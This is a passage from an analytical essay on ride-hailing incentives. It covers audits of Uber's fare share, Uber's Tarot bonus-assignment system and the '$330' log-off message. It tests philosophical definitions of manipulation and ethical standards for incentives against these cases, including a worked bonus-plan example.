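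Uber's average share of each fare stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but the median rose to 29%. Binns and colleagues also found in the records that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips, which made its share of total fares higher than its average share per trip. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Uber also kept 38% more for each hour drivers spent on trips than it did from 2020 to early 2022, although that earlier period included the pandemic.

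Drivers also complained that they could no longer predict their pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on earlier trips and used them to predict pay on later ones. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay about as well as such models had before. Pay was therefore still predictable, at least for a model with more than 60 facts about each trip. Drivers' experience from before 2023 was much less useful, and they had to learn the new pattern from far fewer trips.

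The audit can't show that dynamic pricing caused these changes, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed over the same period, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to take part. According to the audit, Uber does have a reason to want drivers to stay online, because an extra driver waiting for a request makes rides more readily available and Uber doesn't pay for the waiting time.

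Estimates of Uber's share differ widely, partly because people count different things:

| Source | What it covers | Uber's share of fares |
|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | 258 British drivers, after dynamic pricing | 25% average, 29% median |
| *FairFare* | US driver records, 2017 to 2024 | 30% overall |
| Len Sherman | Three drivers in Florida and Texas, about 50,000 trips | About 15% in the early years, over 50% by 2026 |
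| Uber | Its own figure, third quarter of 2025 | 21% |

*FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that collects drivers' records to support labor organizers. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) reports the results of Sherman, who teaches at Columbia Business School. The Rideshare Guy reports that Uber disputes those results and puts its share at 21%. Uber subtracts insurance and outside fees before it calculates that share, which explains at least some of the difference from Sherman's results.

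Sherman also compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver on the same 60-mile route. Uber reported insurance and operating costs ranging from $13.75 to $50 per trip. The time, day and type of service didn't explain the differences, but the reported costs tended to be higher when the passenger paid more or the driver received less. The comparison casts doubt on the reported costs, but it isn't enough to support Sellers's conclusion that the algorithm "is pricing workers", because one driver's trips can't show whether Uber would have paid a different driver more for the same journey.

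The British audit clearly shows that Uber's pay varies from trip to trip. To show that Uber also varies pay by driver, researchers would need to see what it offers two drivers for the same trip at the same moment.

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action in Amsterdam on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries. The suit alleges that Uber's systems are meant to influence drivers' behavior as well as predict it, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026). Economists commissioned for the case estimated that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber has "categorically rejected" the allegations. The audit isn't fully independent of this dispute, because Worker Info Exchange, which announced the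 case, had also helped the researchers collect drivers' data.

### What Uber has said about machine learning

The best evidence on how software chooses bonuses comes from Uber. *Beyond Prediction* (Tulasyan and Aggarwal, 2026) describes Tarot, a system that assigns incentives to individual drivers and couriers. Tarot replaced a process in which staff targeted offers by rules of thumb and the first offer to arrive could block a better one.

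Tarot starts with a list of eligible people and pairs each person with every incentive he could receive. Models trained on past experiments predict what each pairing would cost and what it would change, including trips, food orders, earnings per hour and the share of time drivers are busy. Uber then gives each of these outcomes a weight, and the score for a pairing is

*w*₁Δ*x*₁ + *w*₂Δ*x*₂ + …,

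where Δ*x* is the predicted change in an outcome and *w* its weight. A second program picks the combination of offers with the highest total score that fits the budget.

Suppose a bonus would lead one driver to make 61 trips instead of 60, and another to make 28 instead of 20. If the bonus costs the same for either driver and the company only wants more trips, it would offer the bonus to the second driver. The first doesn't get it because he was going to work hard anyway. This could explain why drivers in the same city report different bonuses, though experiments would also produce differences.

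Whether such a system serves drivers depends heavily on the weights. Uber could give earnings per hour a large weight or none at all, and Tulasyan and Aggarwal don't publish the weights. None of the outcomes they list measures fatigue. They say Uber wants to extend the system to communication strategies and have it test new incentives automatically, feeding the results back into its predictions. They describe Tarot as choosing among existing incentives and don't say that it invents a separate threshold for each driver. The weekly system that Chen and colleagues described divides money among cities.

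Uber has also used machine learning to decide which messages drivers see first. It originally put the information cards in its app's feed in random order, then ranked them by how much money each was likely to be worth to the driver. Uber's *Introducing Carbon Feed for Earners* explains that the company next replaced this ranking with a model trained to predict which cards each driver would click. A click may be a reasonable sign that a card is useful, but a driver might also click because the card worries him.

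Uber's *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, a job advertisement for the team that handles driver incentives, says its systems decide "who, where, when, how, and how much". Uber prefers applicants who know multi-armed bandits and reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The advertisement doesn't show that Uber already sets bonuses this way. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes the company using reinforcement learning, but to match drivers with passengers.

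Less is public about other companies. Wu and colleagues, who simulated how Meituan's couriers respond, cite a paper on a method for setting driver subsidies in a large ride-hailing market. That paper doesn't establish that DiDi, the largest Chinese ride-hailing company, or any other company uses the method to pay drivers. None of these documents shows that a learned model chose the $330 in Streeter's message.

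### What drivers say now

Drivers have to guess at much of this, and their guesses can influence them as much as an actual rule. One of the 15 drivers who met with Binns and colleagues described getting no requests right after rejecting two, and wondering whether the app was ignoring him as a result. He felt he had "better accept whether it suits me or not". The researchers report this as a suspicion, but even if Uber never penalizes a refusal, a driver who believes it does will accept trips he would rather decline. Uber could correct him by explaining the rule.

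Many complaints are simply about pay. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* summarizes a Business Insider survey that checked the 2025 earnings of 12 American gig workers against their tax forms and earnings statements. An Uber driver in Phoenix took in $65,000 but kept about $40,000 after expenses. A Lyft driver in Denver estimated his real rate at about $14 an hour and said the company advertised $30 or more. Twelve people can't represent the industry, but their cases show that drivers can keep much less than the total on their screens. The log-off message described Streeter's $330 as net earnings, but he would have had less after fuel and wear on his car.

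In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers at least 70% of what passengers paid each week, after external fees, and showing them how it divided the payment for each ride. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) compared Los Angeles, where the change came first, with neighboring areas that got it three months later. The study used 47 million trip records supplied by Lyft, which didn't pay the researchers.

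Lyft got considerably more driving by offering drivers a better deal and showing them the terms. It made both changes at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Drivers worked between 8.6% and 33.3% more hours a week for Lyft, depending on the statistical model, and earned more per hour and per trip. Some of the extra hours may have come from drivers switching away from Uber, so total working time probably rose by less.

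### Sorting the features by what they change

These practices differ in what they change for a driver:

| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pay | Quest bonuses, hourly guarantees, trip-by-trip pay, Lyft's 70% guarantee |
| Information | Hidden destinations, demand alerts, invented senders, Lyft's breakdown of each fare |
| Defaults | Automatic queuing, the highlighted "Keep driving" button |
| Feelings about a number or label | The $330 target, Lyft's loss display, progress bars, badges, the appeal of a higher tier |

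Several features belong in more than one row. A Quest changes pay, but its progress bar may also make the last few trips feel more important than the bonus justifies. Lyft's loss display also contained useful information about Friday nights.

Each of these features has a part that could be removed without changing a driver's pay or what he learns about demand. A driver who completes his Quest would still get $195 without the progress bar. Laura's text would still be a tip about a concert without the invented name. If Uber removed the $330 from the log-off message, a driver would lose no pay and learn just as much about demand.

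## Competing definitions of manipulation, tested on the log-off message

The $330 in the log-off message adds nothing to a driver's pay or to what he knows about demand, but that alone doesn't make it manipulative, since the same would be true of a birthday greeting in the app. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation that could settle whether the message is manipulative, and they test each definition on clear cases. It should count guilt trips as manipulation, along with the insinuations Shakespeare's Iago uses to persuade Othello that his wife is unfaithful, but not honest advice.

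Such tests are less conclusive than experiments. When a definition gets a case wrong, its author can deny that the case was clear, and some do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation surveys most of the arguments. Its author, Robert Noggle, defends one of the competing definitions but also reports objections to it.

Suppose a driver has made $320 and is ready to stop, because he would pay $15 to avoid the tiredness of earning another $10. If the app shows him $330 and he takes it as his reference point, loss aversion may double the weight of the missing $10. It then counts as $20, which is more than the $15, so he keeps driving. Nobody has shown that the log-off message works like this, though cab drivers' reference points do seem to move during a shift. Philosophers would disagree about what, if anything, has gone wrong when he changes his mind.

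*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that a person has been manipulated only if the attempt succeeded, just as a person has been deceived only if he ends up believing something false. The paper therefore judges "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to succeed. Nobody can say whether the log-off message changed what Streeter did, so it is more useful to ask whether the message was a manipulative practice than whether it manipulated the driver.

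### Bypassing reason or spoiling it

One natural definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason altogether. The best example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message nobody notices makes people go and buy a drink. Real subliminal advertising is probably far less powerful.

By this standard, the log-off message isn't manipulative, because the driver reads it, understands it and chooses a button. But a lie about demand isn't manipulative by this standard either, because a driver who believes the lie can still reason from it. The standard also excludes nagging and guilt trips, because they give people something to think about. A definition that leaves out all of these is too narrow.

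The philosopher Joseph Raz described manipulation more loosely, as influence that, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but distorts how they make decisions or form goals. This fits a message that suggests a target without changing pay. But the definition becomes too broad if every influence other than rational argument counts as a distortion. Showing drivers vivid pictures of crashes caused by texting would then be manipulation, and so would asking someone to imagine how it feels to be on the receiving end of their own behavior. Treating emotional appeals as a kind of reasoning avoids this result but leaves open which of them are manipulative.

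A more promising idea is that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their own reasons. The victim then fails to do what they have reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. This definition covers lies and guilt trips but not the crash pictures, which draw attention to a real danger.

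The main difficulty is deciding which reasons count. A tired driver has a reason to stop that he may not recognize, while a driver who set out to make $330 has his own reason to continue. A third driver had no figure in mind but will now be annoyed all morning if he stops at $320. Avoiding that annoyance is a reason of sorts to continue, but the app has just created it, so it shouldn't count in the app's favor. Otherwise, any guilt trip would be justified as long as it made its victim feel guilty.

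On Renzo's account, whether the message is manipulative depends largely on whether the driver had any reason to care about $330 before he saw it. If he didn't, and Uber meant the figure to motivate him anyway, the message manipulates him. That could be true even if he needed the money and was right to keep driving, because he would have kept driving for the sake of the number.

### Influence the driver can't see

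Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of how he is being influenced and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their clearest case comes from a leaked Facebook document, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, about identifying moments when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. A teenager who saw an advertisement at such a moment would not know why it had appeared then. Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people this way.

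The usual objection is that people often manipulate others openly. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor what he wants. The same goes for many guilt trips, and for a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which a man openly tempts a coworker, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion.

Susser and colleagues reply that these aren't cases of manipulation. They imagine a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink, and whose friends parade them in front of him. He knows what his friends are doing and can weigh it like anything else, so the decision is still his whether or not he can resist. If he can't, his friends have coerced him, and if he can but doesn't, they have persuaded him with bad reasons.

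This reply is hard to accept. Offering someone a drink isn't a threat, so it isn't coercion in the usual sense, however hard it is to refuse. Most people would also say that Gorin's schemer manipulates his coworker. In other cases, the definition seems too broad. Susser and colleagues say that friends manipulate a man if they quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, even though he already agrees that he should drink less. By that standard, much ordinary tact would count as manipulation.

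They also conclude that the $330 notification itself wasn't manipulative. They accept that Uber designed it to exploit drivers' desire to reach goals, even meaningless ones, but judge it neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the figure to bills a driver had coming due. By contrast, they think Uber clearly did manipulate drivers if it intentionally misled them with maps that mixed current demand with predictions.

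Their verdict on the notification depends on how much a driver has to understand. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped introduce the idea of nudges, asked whether a government that puts graphic pictures on cigarette packs must also explain their psychological effect. Susser and colleagues say no, because smokers can roughly guess why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if officials had taken money from the alcohol industry to turn smokers into drinkers.

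A driver can surely guess that Uber wants him to stay on the road, but he may not guess why the app chose $330. If he took it for a bonus threshold or a normal night's earnings when it was just the next convenient figure above his total, he has misunderstood how the message works on him. Susser and colleagues think Minnesota may have manipulated taxpayers by telling them that 90% of residents paid their taxes, a true figure whose purpose may not have been obvious. If that could be manipulative, it is hard to see why the $330 couldn't be. Uber could largely settle whether it is by asking drivers what they think the number means.

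### Moving the levers

Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant. Desires should match what a person thinks he has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and make things stand out only as much as they matter. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person's levers away from these settings.

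The strength of this account is its range. It covers a swindler who poses as a police officer to get at a woman's savings, and the students who, according to the story, got the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped toward the door. It also explains sulking. Suppose it is Gretel's turn to choose a restaurant, and Hansel sulks to make his preference, which she already knows, weigh more with her than it should.

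The same account explains how a true statement can manipulate. Iago often draws Othello's attention to facts that prove nothing. The $330 could be a red herring of this kind. The driver really is $10 short of it, but that may have no bearing on whether he should go home.

Noggle measures the ideal settings by the influencer's own beliefs, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it. The verdict on the log-off message therefore depends on what Uber's designers thought. If they considered $330 irrelevant to a driver's decision and displayed it to keep him working, they acted manipulatively. If they believed that drivers like to finish on a particular sum and would want to know how close they were, they didn't.

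The philosopher Gillian Brock objected that, under this definition, an advertiser who uses non-rational techniques but sincerely believes in the message is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts the conclusion, and compares such an advertiser to an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat but isn't lying, because he believes it. That is reasonable for deciding whom to blame, but less helpful to a driver, who sees the same screen whatever its designers believed.

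Noggle admits that his test is hard to apply. To know whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Some philosophers instead ask whether the resulting belief, desire or emotion really is faulty. We would then ask whether $330 is relevant to the driver, whatever Uber thought.

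### Pressure short of force

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that some manipulation involves no trickery. In one of his examples, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Mark wants her to eat, but he needn't want her to believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate.

Cases like this suggest that manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an influential history of informed consent, give the example of a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it. He could refuse, but that would be awkward, so he takes it.

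Pressure can't explain all manipulation, because Iago deceives Othello without making him worse off for disagreeing. Most writers who discuss pressure therefore treat it as only one form of manipulation. Some pressure also doesn't seem manipulative. A friend who would be openly disappointed if you missed her wedding puts some pressure on you, but she may just be telling you how she feels.

If the test is how hard it is to say no, the log-off message hardly qualifies. The driver has to tap "Go offline" once more and may dislike stopping $10 short. The pressure would be greater if the prompt kept coming back, or if drivers feared that the app would send them fewer trips after they ignored it.

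Other versions of the pressure account focus more on what the pressure acts on. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that influence is manipulative when someone mainly tries to work on the exploitable parts of a person's motivation instead of convincing him in good faith. Joel Rudinow, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on the subject, defined manipulation as influencing someone through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The log-off message would be manipulative under either definition if Uber chose it because drivers dislike falling short of goals.

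Rudinow's definition covers more cases than definitions based on trickery alone or pressure alone. But it doesn't explain why people use the same word for deceiving Othello and for nagging a parent.

### Weakness of will as the missing link

Noggle (2025) argues in *Manipulation* that trickery and pressure both work by causing the target to make a mistake. Trickery gives him a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure gets him to act against his own judgment about what is best, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. A father makes this second kind of mistake if he buys his son a new phone while still thinking his son doesn't need it.

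The account is attractive because it unites cases that looked unrelated. However, the Stanford entry notes that the philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure always works through weakness of will. Carola may correctly judge that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband. She then acts on her best judgment, yet Mark seems to have manipulated her.

Someone defending Noggle could call Mark's ultimatum coercion, since it is a threat. Klenk's other example is harder to call coercion. Taylor hates drinking but joins in at a hard-drinking fraternity because he needs a cheap room in an expensive city. Nobody has to threaten him, and if he has nowhere else to live, drinking with them may be sensible.

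The log-off message could cause either kind of mistake. The driver might give $330 more importance than it deserves, or he might press "Keep driving" even though he still thinks he should go home.

In the earlier example, though, he compared 20 with 15 and chose the larger. Whether he made a mistake depends on what loss aversion is. If it is an error in judging money, the missing $10 was never worth 20 and he chose wrongly. If it describes what he cares about, he may have acted sensibly on a preference he didn't have a minute earlier. Economists can estimate how much weight people give to losses without settling whether people should give them that much weight.

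If drivers who stayed on regretted it once they had slept and knew how the figure worked, that would be some evidence of a mistake. Regret isn't proof, because a driver may also regret a sensible decision that led to a bad fare. But a company could ask its drivers about regret, which would help it apply the mistake account.

### Whatever works

Klenk thinks earlier philosophers paid too much attention to what manipulators are trying to do. On his account, manipulators are negligent. They choose a way of influencing someone because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to that person. Klenk compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true. The subtitle of *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021), "sometimes hidden, always careless", sums up how his account differs from those that define manipulation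 as hidden influence.

This account handles the case of a school cafeteria manager well. He puts healthy food where students are most likely to pick it up. He wants them to eat better, not to reason badly, so it is hard to say he is trying to trick them. But he relies on placement because it works, whether or not it helps them see why they should eat salad. Klenk thinks this is manipulation, though not everyone will agree.

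His account has more trouble with a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it herself. Klenk thinks she manipulates them, but argues that trickery can't explain why, since it is reasonable to accept good arguments. A defender of the trickery account might say that voters shouldn't act on insincere appeals. But that comes close to saying they shouldn't let anyone manipulate them, which makes the definition circular.

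An easier response is that she isn't manipulating anyone. Voters heard sound arguments and acted on them, so she may be a hypocrite without being a manipulator. Klenk's view is less harsh than it sounds, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong and doesn't require people to care about each other's goals. On his view, someone who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine isn't manipulating its readers, even if they don't care much about those readers, as long as they chose the poster to show them those benefits.

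Klenk turns his idea into two conditions, and someone who breaks either one manipulates. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons. The second is that the chosen method does reveal reasons. Read literally, the second condition would make a manipulator of anyone who sincerely tries to explain something but does it badly. The first condition much better captures the idea of not caring whether a method reveals reasons.

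Under the first condition, Uber was negligent in sending the log-off message if it would have kept the $330 figure even after learning that the number meant nothing to most drivers but still kept them on the road. That negligence would extend even to the few drivers who really were aiming for $330. Uber took some care over drivers' reasons if it would have dropped the figure.

### Reflective choice and matters of degree

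Under Sunstein's definition, as Susser and colleagues quote it from his earlier work, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. In his 2025 book, he likewise describes manipulation as a failure to respect the capacity for reflective choice. He doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea, but thinks an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against some kinds of manipulation.

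This approach fits the case of a surgeon who tells a patient only that an operation has a 90% survival rate, because she knows hearing about the 10% who die might put him off. She says nothing false and applies no pressure, but she makes him less likely to think the risk through.

The weak point in Sunstein's definition is the word "sufficiently". Sunstein says hidden manipulation of a kidnapper might be justified to save the victim. Susser and colleagues reply that if the influence was justified, it must have engaged the kidnapper's reflection sufficiently, so it wasn't manipulation by Sunstein's definition. Sunstein could answer that "sufficient" means enough for the kidnapper to make a considered choice, whether or not he is owed one. That seems right, but someone still has to decide how much reflection an ordinary choice requires.

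The question in the log-off message, "Are you sure you want to go offline?", might make a driver pause and think, but the only information the message gives him is how far he is from $330. A screen meant to help him decide could show how long he had been driving and what he was earning per hour after fuel. By Sunstein's standard, whether the message is manipulative depends on whether drivers think better about stopping with it than without it, and with this wording they probably don't.

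Cohen (2025) goes further in giving up on a strict definition. According to the Stanford entry, he thinks that calling an influence manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a machine. Several features make that comparison more fitting, and none of them is essential:

- The influencer intends to work on the person in this mechanical way.
- The influence gets into the person's head.
- It exploits a psychological vulnerability.
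- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects the person doesn't want.
- It differs from what people would expect in the situation.

The log-off message has some of these features. It is meant to change how the driver feels about his earnings, and it probably exploits a dislike of falling short. It is partly transparent, since he can see the figure but not how the app chose it. Drivers differ in whether they want this effect. The message therefore falls somewhere in the middle. It is closer to clear manipulation for a tired driver with no target than for one who wanted to earn $330 all along.

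Cohen also denies that manipulation is inherently wrong. He argues that it is often a "lubricant" in social life, as when someone soothes another person's insecurities so the two can get along. On this view, a driver could accept that the log-off message is mildly manipulative and still ask what is bad about it. The Stanford entry objects that most people who call something manipulative mean it as a criticism, and Cohen's broad use of the word loses that criticism. A neutral meaning is still useful here because it separates how the message works from whether Uber should send it.

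The disagreement continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Cohen and Noggle scheduled for September 2026, with comments from four more philosophers to follow in March 2027.

### Does anyone have to mean it?

People can manipulate someone without knowing it. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it seems plausible that this is their purpose, even though Joan doesn't consciously plan it. Marcia Baron argues that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how you get them to do it is enough for manipulation. She adds that manipulators may not realize they are doing this.

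Other accounts also require intent. Susser and colleagues require someone to intend the influence to be hidden. Renzo requires intentional interference with a person's reasoning. Noggle's 1996 account requires an intention to lead someone astray. He defends this partly on practical grounds, arguing that it makes little sense to forbid people from doing something they can't tell they are doing.

The disagreement matters more when software chooses the prompt. Suppose Uber's staff write ten log-off prompts, nine about demand or upcoming events and one about how close the driver is to earning a round sum. A multi-armed bandit algorithm tests which one keeps drivers online longest and selects the round-sum prompt. Nobody planned to exploit drivers' dislike of falling short. If manipulation requires such a plan, nobody has manipulated the drivers, even though they see the same prompt they would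 see if a psychologist had designed it for that purpose. Under that definition, a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by not asking why its prompts work.

The Stanford entry sets out several responses to cases like this. One is to say that manipulation never requires intention, and another is to insist that it does and accept that the software isn't manipulating drivers. Some philosophers say that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its influence only resembles manipulation. One can also blame the designers for taking too little care to keep the system from using manipulative methods.

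Klenk's account applies most directly, because the bandit selects whichever message raises hours, whether or not it gives drivers a reason to stay. But the account would also apply if the winning message were an accurate tip about a concert letting out nearby. It seems odd to call a driver who acts on a good tip manipulated just because software selected it for its effect on hours. It would be more sensible to call the selection process careless and judge each message separately.

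Sunstein defines manipulation by how an influence engages a person's reflection, so his definition does not require intent. Noggle's 2025 definition also describes how an influence operates, and its wording could cover software. Cohen treats intention as one feature among several, so a prompt chosen by software could still be fairly manipulative without it.

Holding the designers responsible for carelessness seems the most useful option for incentive schemes. It doesn't require a bandit algorithm to have a mind, and it gives a company a reason to find out why a prompt works. Someone chose the objective, approved the ten candidates and decided whether to investigate the winning one.

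### Four screens at the end of a shift

The differences are easier to see by comparing four screens the driver might get after pressing "Go offline." The first shows only that he has made $320. The second shows that he is $10 short of the $330 target he typed in that afternoon. The third is the log-off message, which also shows that he is $10 short of $330, but he never chose that target. On the fourth, Uber claims that demand is very high nearby, knowing that this is false.

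Of these verdicts, only the "no" for the log-off message under the hidden-influence definition comes directly from the philosophers. The rest come from applying their definitions to the four screens.

| Account | Plain earnings total | Reminder of his own target | Actual log-off message | False claim of high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
| Making reasoning worse (Renzo) | No | No, unless Uber uses a target that serves him badly | Yes, if he had no reason to care about $330 and Uber meant it to move him | Yes |
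| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No | No, but arguably yes if drivers misunderstand the figure | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | No, if Uber thinks the target is relevant | Yes, if Uber thought the figure irrelevant | Yes |
| Non-coercive pressure | No | Hardly | Hardly, unless it is repeated | No |
| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | No | Only if he acts against his better judgment | Yes, if he overrates the figure or acts against his better judgment | Yes |
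| Carelessness (Klenk) | Depends on why Uber shows it | Depends on why Uber shows it | Yes, if Uber would use it whether or not it gave drivers a reason | Yes |
| Reflective choice (Sunstein) | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Cluster of features (Cohen) | Barely | Slightly | Moderately | Strongly |

The accounts largely agree about the two outer screens. The plain total is acceptable on nearly all of them, even though seeing an accurate total might change how long a driver works, because changing someone's behavior isn't enough for manipulation. The false claim counts as manipulation on every account except those based on bypassing reason or on pressure, and few philosophers think either of those covers all manipulation. Agreement about the lie is weak support for any particular definition, though, because people object to lies without needing a theory of manipulation.

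A driver who sets a target in the afternoon may want help sticking to it when he feels lazy at midnight. But by midnight he may also know how tired he is, which he didn't know when he set the target. The reminder helps him overcome weakness of will if his afternoon judgment is the better one, but tempts him to act against his better judgment if the midnight one is. We can't reach a verdict with Noggle's mistake account until we decide which judgment to trust, and the screen doesn't show how tired he is.

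The definitions disagree most about the log-off message, in large part because they focus on different people. For Susser and colleagues, whether the message is manipulative depends on what drivers can see. It depends on what Uber's designers believed in Noggle's early account, and on what they cared about in Klenk's. In the mistake account, it depends on what happens in the driver's mind. Agreeing on all these facts would clarify the disagreement but might not settle which of them matter.

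Suppose Uber added a line saying, "We picked $330 because it's just above what you've made." That would reveal most of what was hidden, and many drivers would probably go home. A driver who still felt the missing $10 as a loss might keep driving. Susser and colleagues would have even less reason to call that manipulation, but on Noggle's mistake account it could still be manipulation if the driver knew he ought to stop.

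## Whether a real payment can manipulate: ethical and legal standards

Uber paid nothing extra for reaching $330, so the log-off message is easy to criticize as manipulative. If the app had instead offered Streeter $20 for three more trips, the money would have given him a real reason to stay. A driver who weighs $20 against going home and takes the money seems to be doing what people do when a good argument persuades them, so it is hard to see how a company could manipulate someone by paying him.

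Real gifts can still manipulate people, as Joan's extravagant presents to her relatives did. A driver can also respond to a real reason and give it far too much weight. Suppose he would turn down $20 for three trips if the app described the offer plainly, but accepts when the app adds a ten-minute countdown that restarts whenever it runs out. The app does pay the $20, but he accepts only because the countdown misleads him about the deadline.

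People can therefore object to the amount of a bonus, the rule that decides who gets it, or the way the app presents it. Some of these objections have nothing to do with manipulation.

### Incentives as trade and as power

In *Ethics and Incentives*, the political theorist Ruth Grant (2006) treats incentives as a form of power rather than a kind of trade. Like coercion and persuasion, they are a way for some people to get others to do what they want. An incentive viewed only as a trade looks harmless as long as the other person agreed to it voluntarily. Grant also asks whether it has a legitimate purpose and what it does to the character of the people involved.

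A Cato Institute review repeats an example from her later book that shows why agreement may not be enough. A state legislator suggested paying poor women $1,000 to have their tubes tied. The money would be real and any woman could refuse, yet many people would find the offer objectionable because of the state's goal and its use of the women's poverty.

*Strings Attached* (Grant, 2012) also considers how incentives affect character. A Times Higher Education review of the book mentions schemes that pay children for better test scores. A child might study more for the money but come to see studying as something people do only for pay.

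Grant's three standards apply to a driver's bonus, though the third is hard to use. A bonus for working on New Year's Eve, when thousands of people need a ride home, has a good purpose, while one that keeps too many drivers idle so that passengers never wait has a worse one. Whether drivers accept voluntarily depends partly on the rest of their pay, since a driver who can't cover his car payments without the bonus has little freedom to refuse it. As for character, a driver who once stopped when he felt tired might learn to stop when the progress bar fills up, which would be a loss, but this effect is speculative.

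These standards test whether an incentive is legitimate, not whether it manipulates. The sterilization offer could fail them even if the state explained every term and motive to the women.

### Offers that are too tempting

Medical researchers have argued for decades about payments that are too tempting. In 1979, the Belmont Report, which set out ethical principles for American research on human subjects, warned that an excessive or improper reward could unduly influence people's decision to take part. Research ethicists call this undue inducement. They worry that someone who badly needs $5,000 will skim the list of side effects.

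The standard reply is that a better offer only adds an option, since anyone who doesn't want to take part can refuse and be no worse off. In 2005, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel added that ethics committees should already have rejected any study with unreasonable risks. A large payment doesn't draw people into a bad bargain if the risks are reasonable, and cutting the payment won't make a study with unreasonable risks acceptable.

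Experiments give the worry only limited support. In two trials published in 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues offered patients different amounts, up to $500, to join real studies, and found no sign that larger offers made patients less sensitive to risk. The economist Sandro Ambuehl found a subtler effect when he offered people money to eat insects. Those offered larger sums were more likely to choose a video about the advantages of eating insects over one about the disadvantages. This suggests that money can affect which facts people look at before they decide, though choosing that video may be a reasonable way to prepare for something they would probably do anyway.

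Emanuel's reply is less reassuring for drivers, because no ethics committee checks whether a shift is safe before a platform offers a bonus for finishing it. If a driver has already worked eleven hours, $100 for one more trip may well lead him to accept a bad bargain.

Refusing an offer leaves a person no worse off only if everything else stays the same. If a platform introduces a bonus and also cuts the ordinary rate, a driver who ignores the bonus earns less than before for the same work.

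### Forty trips and thirty-nine

Suppose a platform has been paying drivers $12 a trip. It switches to $10 a trip plus a $100 bonus for completing 40 trips in a week. It describes the new terms accurately and always pays what it owes.

| Trips in the week | Flat rate of $12 | $10 a trip, plus $100 at 40 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $360 | $300 |
| 39 | $468 | $390 |
| 40 | $480 | $500 |
| 49 | $588 | $590 |
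| 50 | $600 | $600 |
| 60 | $720 | $700 |

A driver who completes 39 trips earns $78 less than he would at the flat rate. One more trip would have brought him $110. The new plan pays more only to drivers who complete 40 to 49 trips.

The new plan is a good deal for a driver only if he is likely enough to earn the bonus. Suppose he knows he will finish with either 39 or 40 trips, and let *p* be his chance of reaching 40. He expects to earn 390 + 110*p* dollars under the new plan and 468 + 12*p* under the old one. These are equal when *p* is 78/98, or about 80%. A driver with a 60% chance earns about $19 a week less on average under the new plan, even though he gets the bonus more often than not.

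Like Uber's Quests, the plan also makes the last trip unusually valuable. At the flat rate, a driver who has done 39 trips by Sunday night gets $12 for another, and he can go home if he is too tired for that to be worth it. Under the new plan, going home would cost him $110. If he keeps driving, he is responding correctly to the money, but the company has raised the cost of stopping when he is tired.

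This is a fair objection to the rule, but it doesn't show that the company has manipulated anyone. A driver who knows his odds can judge the plan. The case for manipulation becomes much stronger if the company counts on drivers to overestimate their chances. The company can look up what share of drivers with similar records reached 40 trips, while a driver can't. If the offer stated that share, he could compare it with the 80% he needs.

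If the company had kept the $12 rate and added the $100 on top, nobody would earn less for the same trips, which would resolve most of the complaint about pay. The tired driver on Sunday night would still be a concern, because his last trip would be worth $112.

### Disrespect and harm

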